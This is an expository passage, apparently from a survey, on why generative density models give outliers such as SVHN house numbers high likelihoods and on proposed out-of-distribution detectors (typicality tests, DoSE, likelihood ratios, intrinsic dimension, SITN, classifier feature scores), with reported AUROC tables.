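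where d is the number of values in the image and L(x) is its compressed size in bits per dimension. A high S marks an outlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a normal photograph needs 3.5 bits under the flow and 5.5 bits as a file, while a house number needs 2.4 and 3.2. The density alone makes the house number look more normal. After the subtraction the scores are −2.0 and −0.8, and the house number is the outlier, because the flow improves on the compressor by less.

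The formula is a version of the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) from the previous section. A general-purpose compressor implicitly defines a probability distribution in which images that compress to fewer bits are more probable, so the file size can be used to calculate q(x). The formula therefore implicitly assumes that outliers follow the compressor's distribution.

For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.0% on SVHN instead of 8.3%, 93.1% on traffic signs instead of 60.9%, and 73.6% on CIFAR-100 instead of 58.2%. These figures are probably too high because, as Schirrmeister and colleagues noticed, the evaluation used the flow's training images as its normal images. When Serrà and colleagues treated CIFAR-10 images that were not in the training set as outliers, the AUROC was 61.8%. It should have been 50%, so part of the score reflects whether an image was in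 the training set.

Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test with PNG and unused images and got 75.4% on SVHN. They also tried the reverse case, in which house numbers are normal and CIFAR-10 photographs are outliers. The plain density had an AUROC of 98.3%, and the correction lowered it to 74.4% because it subtracted much of the complexity that helped identify the photographs as outliers.

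### Dividing by a second density model

A second density model can take the place of the compressor. The outlier score is then

log p_background(x) − log p(x)

If smooth surfaces and empty backgrounds raise the likelihood equally under both models, that effect cancels, and what is left should depend on content. Choosing the background model again means making a guess about q.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains the background model on randomly altered normal data. The alterations are meant to destroy the content but keep background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. On bacterial DNA sequences, where the background statistic is the share of the letters G and C, the ratio reached an AUROC of 75.5% and depended less on that share than the plain density did. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Schirrmeister and colleagues quote an AUROC of 93.1%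 for this method.

Researchers still have to choose how strongly to alter the data used to train the background model. If they alter it too little, the background model also learns the content, and subtracting its score removes some of the signal along with the noise. Serrà and colleagues add that both models must capture the background equally well, or the subtraction won't fully remove its effect.

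Schirrmeister and colleagues instead trained the background model on 80 Million Tiny Images, as a stand-in for photographs in general. Their results show how much the two models have to match:

| Normal images | Outliers | Glow alone | Glow with a Glow background | Glow with a PixelCNN++ background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8% | 93.9% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 66.8% | 53.4% |
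| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

PixelCNN++ worked about as well as a background for another PixelCNN++ as Glow did for Glow. But it models photographs so much better than Glow that a ratio mixing the two mostly measures the difference between their designs. When both models have the same design, the correction works very well on house numbers but only weakly on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like those of CIFAR-10 but show other objects. If "in-distribution" is defined by class, these are exactly the images a detector should find.

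They also tried using only part of the density. Glow sets aside some of its output numbers early and processes the rest further, and the numbers from the last stage mainly encode an object's overall shape. The early stages contribute most of the total density, and their contributions are similar between flows trained on different collections. The last stage's contribution correlates much less between flows (0.26 on average, against 0.99 for the full density) and is a much better outlier score. This score needs no second collection of images, but it relies on outliers having unusual shapes.

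### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, work from an identity that earlier researchers had derived. Let P be the source of normal images, Q the source of outliers, and m the model's density. Then

average of log m under P − average of log m under Q = KL(Q‖m) − KL(P‖m) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model fits a distribution and is zero for a perfect match. The detector works only if the left side is positive. If normal images are much more varied than outliers, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number and can outweigh the other terms.

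The traffic signs in the previous section show that this can happen even with a perfect model. P produced four signs with probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 1.72 bits. Q₃ produced only "give way", so its entropy is 0. KL(P‖m) is also 0 because the model matches P exactly, and KL(Q₃‖m) is 1.32 bits. The total is 1.32 − 1.72 = −0.40 bits, so the outliers look more normal on average than signs from P.

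Kim and Yoon try to fix the problem by adding noise to the outliers to raise their entropy. In a first test, they added noise only to the house numbers. The AUROC rose to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two to three grey levels, which a person would hardly notice. This fits the account by Kirichenko and colleagues, since the noise in a pixel can't be predicted from its neighbours.

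A real detector doesn't know which images are outliers. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), therefore uses a second network to decide how much noise to add:

1. A classifier pretrained on ImageNet computes the features of every normal training image and stores them.
2. For a new image, SPEM finds the highest similarity λ between its features and the stored ones. The maximum is 1.
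3. It adds noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ) to the image, where α is a constant.
4. It flags the image if the noisy version has a low density under the flow.

Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with older repairs on ten pairs of collections, using the same kind of flow throughout. Six of the pairs are enough to show the pattern in AUROC:

| Normal images / outliers | Density alone | Compression correction | Likelihood ratio | SPEM | Similarity λ alone |
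|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 2.6% | 79.4% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 63.5% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 88.0% | 88.1% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 57.4% | 18.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 97.9% | 34.1% | 8.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

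The older repairs help with house numbers but can ruin pairs that the plain density handled well. With MNIST as the normal collection, the likelihood ratio turned an AUROC of 97.9% into 8.7%. (Digits against clothes, in the third row, isn't reversed here at all, so even the best-known failures depend on the flow and on how one prepares the images.)

The last column shows that the similarity alone, with no density model, did at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, it did about as well as SPEM. In that case the flow measures only how strong the noise is, which λ has already determined. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim to beat λ.

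They argue that the flow can contribute when the similarity is less reliable. To test this, they replaced λ with random numbers that alone would give an AUROC of about 76%, and SPEM reached between 78% and 82%. The flow did add information, but the normal images in this test were house numbers, for which the plain density already scored above 99%, so using the density without the random numbers would have worked far better.

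The experiments explain the reversal convincingly. As a detector, though, SPEM relies for image content on the features of a network trained with ImageNet's labels, so it implicitly assumes that these features already separate outliers from normal images.

### Better models and newer models

Improving a density model can make it worse at detecting outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested flows of several sizes that were trained on CelebA, using CIFAR-10 as outliers. The flows that modeled faces worst were also poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the flows modeled faces better.

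They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its average error gives an approximate bound on the density. This error worked reasonably well for detecting images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures such as stripes. The generator often restored noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them, much as the flow trained on clothes could fill in digits.

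*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms that simple images also get higher likelihoods in rectified flows, a newer type of generator that turns noise into images along nearly straight paths. These results don't cover every recent model, but they make it unlikely that the reversal was specific to the networks of 2018.

### Why tables are different

The reversal is rare in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a simple flow on all 47 tables of a public benchmark and compared it with 13 other detectors. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%, and the runner-up had 83.6%. Its AUROC fell below 50% on only one table, which describes yeast proteins, and most of the other detectors also fell below 50% on that table.

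Kim and colleagues count a result as a true reversal only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and every one of those wins is by a large margin. No table met this condition. The test is lenient on the flow, because one narrow win by another detector is enough to rule out a reversal. But using the widest win instead of the narrowest still produced no reversals, since no detector beat the flow by more than 17 percentage points on any table.

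They give two reasons for the difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a small disadvantage per dimension adds up. The columns of a table are also less closely related than neighbouring pixels, so most of the density a flow assigns can't come from one rule that every input obeys. As evidence, they estimate that the number of independent directions in which the data vary is at most 2% of the number of pixel values in four image collections, compared with 39% to 81% of the number of columns in four example tables.

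The number of dimensions only partly explains the failure on images. Kim and colleagues reduced CIFAR-100 photographs and images of house numbers to fewer and fewer dimensions and trained a flow on the photographs each time. With 1,024 dimensions, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 8.4%. With 30, fewer than many of the tables have, it was 34.9%, so the flow still usually scored house numbers as more normal than the photographs.

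## Why high density does not mean normal

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher density than photographs, and a better flow might not fix this. A perfect flow would return the true density of the source at every image, but researchers disagree about what that density is for a house number and whether a detector could use it. They have four explanations of the failure, and each suggests a different repair.

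### The typical set

The image with the highest density can be one that the source practically never produces. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain this with a bell curve in many dimensions. Imagine a source that picks each of an image's 3,072 values independently from a standard bell curve, with 0 standing for mid-grey. An image x at distance r from the plain grey image has the log-density

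log p(x) = −1,536 · log(2π) − r²/2

The density is highest for plain grey, where r = 0. But r² is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072 for almost every sample. About 99.5% of samples have a radius within 2 of √3,072 ≈ 55.4. Their log-density is about 1,536 nats below plain grey's, where each nat (the unit of natural logarithms) is a factor of about 2.72 in density. Plain grey therefore has about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density of an ordinary sample, yet the source never generates anything that looks like it.

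The reason is that shells farther from the centre have much more volume. The density in a thin shell at radius 27.7 is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than in an equally thin shell at radius 55.4, but the outer shell has about 10⁹²⁴ times the volume. A sample is therefore about 10⁴²⁴ times more likely to land in the outer shell.

The typical set makes this exact. Let H be the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over all samples. For a tolerance ε, the typical set contains every image x with

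|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the bell curve, this condition becomes ½ · |3,072 − r²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell. With ε = 100 nats, the shell contains about 99% of samples, and plain grey is far from it.

Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that images of house numbers resemble the plain grey image. They assume that nearly all samples lie in the typical set, and that some outliers lie outside it in regions of higher density. If so, a detector should flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. As evidence, they note that their flow trained on FashionMNIST gives an all-black image the highest density of any image they tried, but never generates one.

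Newer image generators have the same property. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) start from a partly noisy image and steer a diffusion model towards the highest density it can reach, instead of drawing a random sample. The results have much higher densities than anything the model normally generates. Depending on the amount of starting noise, they are blank images, cartoon drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contain no cartoons. For a model of faces, the correlation between density and the amount of information in the image was 97%, with simpler images getting higher densities.

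### The typicality test and DoSE

Nalisnick and colleagues turn the definition into a test for batches of images. They compute a batch's average log-density and measure its distance from the average for the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches of the same size from normal images not used for training, and choose the distance that 99% of those batches fall within.

With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's, even when each batch had 150 images. With a flow trained on CelebA faces, the test failed completely to detect CIFAR-10 images, which had almost the same log-densities as faces. Their average log-density was even closer to the training average than that of new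 faces.

A car has to judge images one at a time. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) applies the typicality test to single images and then extends it. A flow's log-density is the sum of a noise term and a volume term, and different pairs of terms can have the same sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that the terms are about −4,000 and 11,000 for normal images but −5,000 and 12,000 for outliers. The log-density is about 7,000 for both, so the typicality test can't separate them, although either term alone could.

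Their detector, the density of states estimator or DoSE, uses the terms as well as the sum:

1. Compute the noise term, the volume term and the log-density of every training image.
2. Fit a smoothed histogram to each of the three quantities.
3. For a new image, look up how common each of its three values is, and add the logarithms of these frequencies.
4. Flag the image if the total is too low.

Morningstar and colleagues report these AUROC figures for Glow flows:

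| Normal images | Outliers | Density alone | Typicality test, single images | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.4% | 87.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 91.4% | 84.8% | 97.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 40.4% | 63.4% | 86.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs, upside down | 50.5% | 50.1% | 53.3% |

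DoSE nearly solves the well-known failure and still works in the easy direction. But it does little better than guessing when the outliers are photographs of other objects, and it can barely distinguish an upright horse from an upside-down one.

### Two objections to typicality

The bell curve may be a poor guide to photographs. The theorem that a typical set holds nearly all the probability is about long sequences of independent draws. It applies to a single sample from the bell curve because the sample's 3,072 values are independent, but the pixels of a photograph depend on one another.

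Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate log-probabilities for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Two such networks, trained on separate sets of photographs, gave nearly the same value for each image, so the estimates don't depend much on the choice of training photographs. The values covered a broad range, with densely textured images at the low end and sparse ones at the high end, instead of clustering around an average as they would for samples from a high-dimensional bell curve. A detector that accepts this whole range can let through many outliers, but one that accepts only the middle rejects normal photographs, such as a bird against an empty sky.

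The second objection applies even where the theorem holds. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that choosing the typical set over other sets is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time and is flipped 3,072 times, the typical set consists of sequences with about 2,304 heads. It leaves out the sequence of all heads, which is about 10³⁶⁶ times as likely as any one sequence with exactly 2,304. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. So if all heads should be flagged because it lies outside a small set that holds nearly all the probability, the sequence it replaced should be flagged for the same reason.

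The typical set's distinctive property is that its members are about equally likely, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath see no reason why a detector should need that. A gambler who sees 3,072 heads in a row has good reason to be suspicious, since a two-headed coin produces them every time. But this reason is a guess about where outliers come from, the q of the likelihood ratio, and doesn't depend on the idea of a typical set.

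### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the problem to the model instead. They assume that house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10's source, so a flow that gives house numbers any density is wrong. They defend this assumption by arguing that if the supports overlapped, CIFAR-10's source could also produce some house numbers, and no detector could separate the two collections perfectly, even in principle, which is hard to believe of frogs and house numbers.

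A flow can be wrong in this way and still generate good pictures. A version of their example with discrete images shows how. Suppose the source produces a million different images equally often, and there are 100 outliers. A perfect model gives each normal image a probability of one in a million and each outlier zero. Another model moves 0.01% of the total probability from the normal images to the outliers, split equally. Each outlier then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each normal image. Yet only one generated picture in 10,000 is an outlier, and the average log-probability of normal images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. An engineer who checked the pictures and the log-probabilities would probably not notice the error.

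House numbers have about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of photographs, but they can still hold almost no probability if they occupy a small enough volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a region 47% as wide as another in every direction has about 10¹⁰⁰⁷ times less volume, which more than offsets that difference in density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find a large difference in volume plausible because far more arrays of pixels look textured than smooth.

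Ordinary training does little to stop a model from giving probability to images unlike those it was trained on. It penalises the model without limit for giving a training image zero probability, but hardly at all for spreading a little probability elsewhere. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained a PixelCNN++ to also lower the density of known outliers, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with a flow, and the density of normal images stayed high.

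On this account, the typicality test and DoSE work because they correct for a known error. If a model mistakenly gives outliers very high densities, both methods can detect them because those densities are far from the average, whether or not typical sets are relevant.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that house numbers lie outside the support, because slight noise makes every array of pixels possible. This makes little practical difference to a low-density detector. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, and a house number differs from a photograph by 50 levels in every value, the noise around that photograph gives the house number a density about 10⁴¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times lower than the photograph's. A detector using a perfect flow would therefore still flag the house number. The assumption that outliers lie outside the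 support is weaker for those the source occasionally produces, such as a vandalised sign on a German road.

Pictures generated by a flow are a harder case for the theory, because the flow's density is exact for them by definition. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) compared such pictures with real outliers. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own pictures notably lower densities than it gave the outliers, so an exact density can fail to detect outliers too. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath could reply that this result needn't hold for photographs, because a flow gives every array of pixels some density, and its support therefore overlaps with that of any other distribution of images.

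### Densities depend on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that we can infer little about whether an image is normal from a density above zero, even if that density is exact. Changing how we describe an object changes its density but not whether it is normal.

Density depends on how an image is measured, even when the measurement is a single number. Suppose photographs have an average brightness x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that bright ones are more common. An engineer could record x² or x³ instead without losing information, since x can be recovered from either. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is the old one divided by the factor by which the change stretches the scale at that point, which is 2x for x² and 3x² for x³. The new density is therefore 1 everywhere for x² and 2/(3x) for x³, which is highest for the darkest photographs.

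| Recorded number | Density of a dark photograph (x = 0.1) | Density of a bright photograph (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.67 | 0.74 |

A low-density detector scores the dark photograph as more anomalous in the first row and the bright one in the last. In the middle row it scores them equally, because x² is the cumulative distribution function, the share of photographs with a brightness of x or less. Replacing each brightness with that share always makes the density 1 everywhere. The typicality test fails too, because every photograph now has exactly the average log-density.

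The same trick works on whole images if one transforms the values in turn, using the distribution of each value given the earlier ones. Le Lan and Dinh also prove two more general results, for densities that are above zero throughout a convex region:

- An invertible change of a single coordinate can give the images almost any densities one likes, and so any ranking.
- In two or more dimensions, a change can swap the densities of a normal image and an outlier and leave the distribution as a whole exactly as it was. One first makes the density uniform, then twists a small region so that the two points change places, and finally undoes the first step.

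They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The blacks occupy a cube with a volume of 1,000, and white and dark grey each occupy a cube with a volume of 1. Black and white therefore have the same density, about 0.001, and dark grey has 0.0001. A detector with the exact density flags the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see, and accepts the white ones, which stand out. (The example isn't entirely fair to the detector, because the dark grey pixels really are the rarest.)

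### What the invariance principle demands

Le Lan and Dinh derive from these results the principle that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, re-encoding the images in an invertible way should not change a detector's results. They take the idea from classification, where researchers have trained classifiers on JPEG files and even on encrypted images while keeping the same labels, because a label describes the object in the picture.

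A detector that satisfies the principle and uses only the true distribution must treat all images within the support alike. The swap described above moves a normal image to the outlier's place without changing the distribution, so the detector has to treat both images the same way. The same argument applies to any other pair of images in the support. An engineer who accepts the principle therefore has to supply some knowledge that the distribution doesn't contain.

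One way to supply the missing information is to guess the density q of the outliers. The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. In the brightness example, suppose outliers have density q = 1 at every x. At x = 0.1 the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. If the engineer records x² instead, q becomes 1/0.2 = 5 and p becomes 1, so the ratio is still 5. A low-density detector also uses this ratio, with a constant q, but the choice of coordinates determines which outlier density is constant.

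This argument has two limits. First, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so if house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, no change of coordinates can rank them above photographs. Second, digital images are discrete, so each has a probability, and renaming the images doesn't change it. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their method doesn't carry over directly to discrete images, but they note that somebody still has to decide which images count as the same, for example when resizing or rounding, and that choice changes the probabilities.

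An engineer could also reject the principle and defend pixel values as a sensible choice of coordinates. Nobody designed pixel values either to fool a detector or to help one. Le Lan and Dinh mention that manufacturers tuned film and sensors to reproduce a reference picture called the Shirley card, and that photographs often go through further processing before anyone trains a model on them.

### Thin regions and intrinsic dimension

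Kamkari and colleagues attribute the paradox to the shape of the regions that outliers occupy. The intrinsic dimension at an image is the number of independent directions in which it can change slightly and remain the same kind of image. A sheet of paper in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2, and a thread has 1. If outliers lie in a thin, thread-like region, a model can give them a very high density but almost no probability.

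Their example is a three-dimensional model that mixes two bell curves far apart. The bell curve for normal images is shaped like a sheet, and the one for outliers is shaped like a thread. Suppose the large widths are 1, the small ones are 10⁻⁸, and one sample in a million comes from the thread. The density at the centre of each bell curve is its share of the samples divided by the product of its three widths and (2π)^(3/2) ≈ 15.7.

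| | Sheet (normal images) | Thread (outliers) |
|---|---|---|
| Widths | 1, 1 and 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸, 1 and 10⁻⁸ |
| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Share of samples | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Density at the centre | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁸ |
| Volume (share divided by density) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The outliers are about 100 times denser, but a million samples contain on average only one of them. The thread is denser whenever its small width is less than its large width multiplied by its share. Here the small width is 10⁻⁸ and the product is 10⁻⁶.

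This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. If the outliers had the higher intrinsic dimension, a region of high density around them would cover a large volume and hold a lot of probability. The model would then generate outliers, which it doesn't. The example doesn't explain why a model would put extra density on house numbers. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows assign higher density to images with predictable pixels.

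To measure intrinsic dimension at an image, they examine how the flow turns noise into that image. Some small changes to the noise alter the image noticeably, and others hardly alter it. The estimate is the number of independent directions in which changing the noise alters the image by more than a threshold, which they set using only the training images. Their detector uses two further thresholds, one for density and one for intrinsic dimension. It flags an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its intrinsic dimension is low.

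The AUROC figures below are for flows. Kamkari and colleagues got similar results with diffusion models.

| Normal images | Outliers | Density alone | Compression correction | Likelihood ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 83.5% | 29.9% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 65.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 93.9% | 66.6% | 95.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 77.1% | 30.2% | 98.7% |
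| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 100.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 100.0% |

The last column somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice. A detector with two thresholds has many possible settings for each rate of false alarms, and the calculation uses whichever setting catches the most outliers. An engineer without outliers to test on wouldn't know which setting to choose. The method also can't score below density alone, because one of the possible settings ignores intrinsic dimension. This partly explains why it does no harm in the last two rows, where the older repairs do.

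Guth and colleagues found a very tight inverse relationship between density and volume among photographs, which fits this account's idea that high densities go with small volumes. But they also found that the dimension around an image varies greatly between ordinary photographs. Some have neighbourhoods that extend in every direction, while others have neighbourhoods that extend in far fewer, even at scales finer than one grey level. A threshold on dimension will therefore tend to reject the plainer normal photographs along with the outliers.

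### Testing the noise: SITN

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, ignore the density and examine the noise that a flow computes from an image. They use a continuous normalising flow, which moves an image to its noise gradually along a smooth path instead of through a stack of layers. If the flow is good and the image is normal, the resulting 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. Their method, SITN, checks this in three steps:

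1. The Anderson-Darling test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the numbers as a group depart from a bell curve.
2. A Fourier transform measures the strength of each wave in the noise. The standard deviation of these strengths, divided by their mean, should be close to 1, and a regular pattern pushes it higher.
3. SITN converts both results into percentiles among unused normal images, and the larger percentile is the outlier score.

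Nalisnick and colleagues had tried a simpler check that only measured whether the noise lay near the expected radius. It flagged just 35% of 25-image batches of house numbers when used with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. Noise can have the right radius and still contain an obvious checkerboard, which the second step can catch.

Bomatter and colleagues ran the older methods on the same modern flows:

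| Normal images | Outliers | Density alone | Typicality test | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 77.6% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

DoSE falls from 97.6% in the earlier table to 43.2% here when faces are the outliers, so its earlier success depended on the flow or on how the researchers prepared the images. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images with the highest typicality scores were normal CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, as expected from the broad range that Guth and colleagues measured.

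SITN also has trouble with plain backgrounds. The flow leaves large flat areas visible in the noise, even for normal photographs, and the Anderson-Darling test then flags those photographs. The threshold comes from normal images, so an engineer can still set the false alarm rate in advance, and a poor flow only makes SITN miss more outliers.

Bomatter and colleagues also count SITN's detection of damaged CIFAR-10 photographs as a success. Its AUROC averages 85% over 19 kinds of damage, compared with 78% for DoSE. By the class definition, these photographs are normal as long as the object is recognisable, so an engineer who uses that definition would want an AUROC near 50%.

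In theory, SITN is vulnerable to the swap that Le Lan and Dinh describe. A perfect flow turns the whole collection of normal images into bell-curve noise, but that doesn't determine where it sends any single image. Another equally perfect flow could send a given outlier to noise that passes both tests. SITN therefore relies on how networks behave in practice, and the experiments support relying on this for these three collections.

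### Where the explanations conflict

The estimation-error and thin-region theories largely agree. In both the million-image example and the sheet-and-thread example, the model's densities are badly wrong even though its probabilities are almost right. Kamkari and colleagues also find it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common. But they object to calling the model a poor fit, and they propose extracting more information from it, whereas Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath want to train it differently.

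Typicality is compatible with both if it concerns the model. A flow may have dense regions that it never samples, whether or not the real source has any. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the flow's typical set, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that later researchers applied the idea to the photographs. Only the later version contradicts them, because it requires CIFAR-10's source to have a high density at images of house numbers.

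The argument about coordinates most weakens the typicality test, which accepts every image once a change of coordinates makes the density uniform. It weakens intrinsic dimension less, because a smooth invertible change can bend a one-dimensional thread but can't make it two-dimensional. The estimate of intrinsic dimension can still change, though, because it counts the directions in which the data is wider than a threshold, and stretching the thread's thin directions by a factor of 10⁸ would raise the count.

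The repairs also share a weakness. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that typicality tests, likelihood ratios and complexity corrections all reduce an image to one or a few numbers derived from the model's likelihood. By Proposition 1 of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, some outliers will always match normal images on such a score. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that photographs of unfamiliar objects come close to matching them. Photographs of a blue stop sign probably would too, since they vary in as many ways as photographs of a red one.

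For an engineer, the main open question is whether to invest in better density models. If the true density of house numbers is zero, a good enough model will detect them without a further test, but if the density is high, even a perfect model will need a further test. Collecting more photographs can't easily settle this, because both theories predict that the photographs will almost never include a house number.

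## Classifier features and confidence as substitutes for a definition

A density model learns to predict every pixel in an image, including the sky behind a stop sign, while a classifier learns to predict only the label. The classifier's features therefore come closer to concepts such as "stop sign", which nobody can define in pixels, and a detector can use them in place of a definition. The detector flags an image if its features are far from those of the training images, or if the classifier gives no class a high probability.

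### Three outlier scores

The simplest score is the negative of the largest class probability, usually called the maximum softmax probability:

D(x) = −max over classes i of p(class i | x)

Suppose the toy network with the classes "stop", "give way" and "no entry" receives a photo of a stop sign half hidden by a branch, and then a photo of a tomato.

| Photograph | Logits | Class probabilities | Outlier score |
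|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden stop sign | 2, 1.5, 0 | 57.4%, 34.8%, 7.8% | −0.574 |
| Tomato | 3, 0, 0 | 90.9%, 4.5%, 4.5% | −0.909 |

The sign has the higher score, so any threshold low enough to flag the tomato also flags the sign. Other confidence scores use the largest logit, the entropy of the class probabilities, or the energy, which combines all the logits. They all rank these two photographs the same way.

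The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and measures how far an image's features h(x) lie from the nearest class. An engineer computes the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary within classes. The score is

D(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is calculated by squaring each feature's difference from the class average, dividing by that feature's variance, and adding up the results. In a network with only two features, for example, the first might average 10 among stop signs with a variance of 4, and the second might average 2 with a variance of 0.25. All other classes are further away.

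- Image A has features 14 and 2, so its score is 4²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 4.
- Image B has features 10 and 4, so its score is 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.

A is twice as far from the average stop sign in ordinary distance, but B gets the higher score because the second feature hardly varies among normal stop signs. In effect, the detector models the density of the features with one bell curve per class.

The nearest-neighbour method rescales each image's list of features to length 1 and measures the distance r from the new image to its k-th closest training image. It does not assume that the features follow bell curves. A long distance indicates low density. An estimate of that density is (k − 1) / (N · V), where N is the number of training images and V is the volume of a ball of radius r.

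Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, imagine 50,000 random points in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube containing ten of them needs sides of about 0.9958, because 0.9958²⁰⁴⁸ is about 10/50,000. The ten nearest points are therefore spread across almost the full width of the larger cube. Ghosal, Sun and Li also prove that neighbour distances can understate the difference in density between normal and abnormal regions by an amount that grows like (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2), where m is the number of features. With k = 10 and N = 50,000, the first term is 0.014 for two features, 0.43 for ten and 0.996 for 2,048.

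Their remedy is to train the network to use fewer features at a time. For each image, the network computes each class's logit from only the features that contribute most to that logit, so a tail can count towards "dog" without affecting "bird". The detector then measures neighbour distances as before. With CIFAR-100 as the normal collection, average FPR95 fell from 47.2% to 31.3%, and classification accuracy rose slightly. The gain was smaller for outliers that resemble the normal images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal collection, FPR95 on these outliers fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, about the same as the energy score's 50.6% without retraining. The method keeps the features that distinguish the trained classes from each other, but a new class may differ from them in other ways.

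### What the features leave out

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this problem affects every detector built on an ordinary classifier. Feature scores measure whether an image has unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether its label is in doubt. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data.

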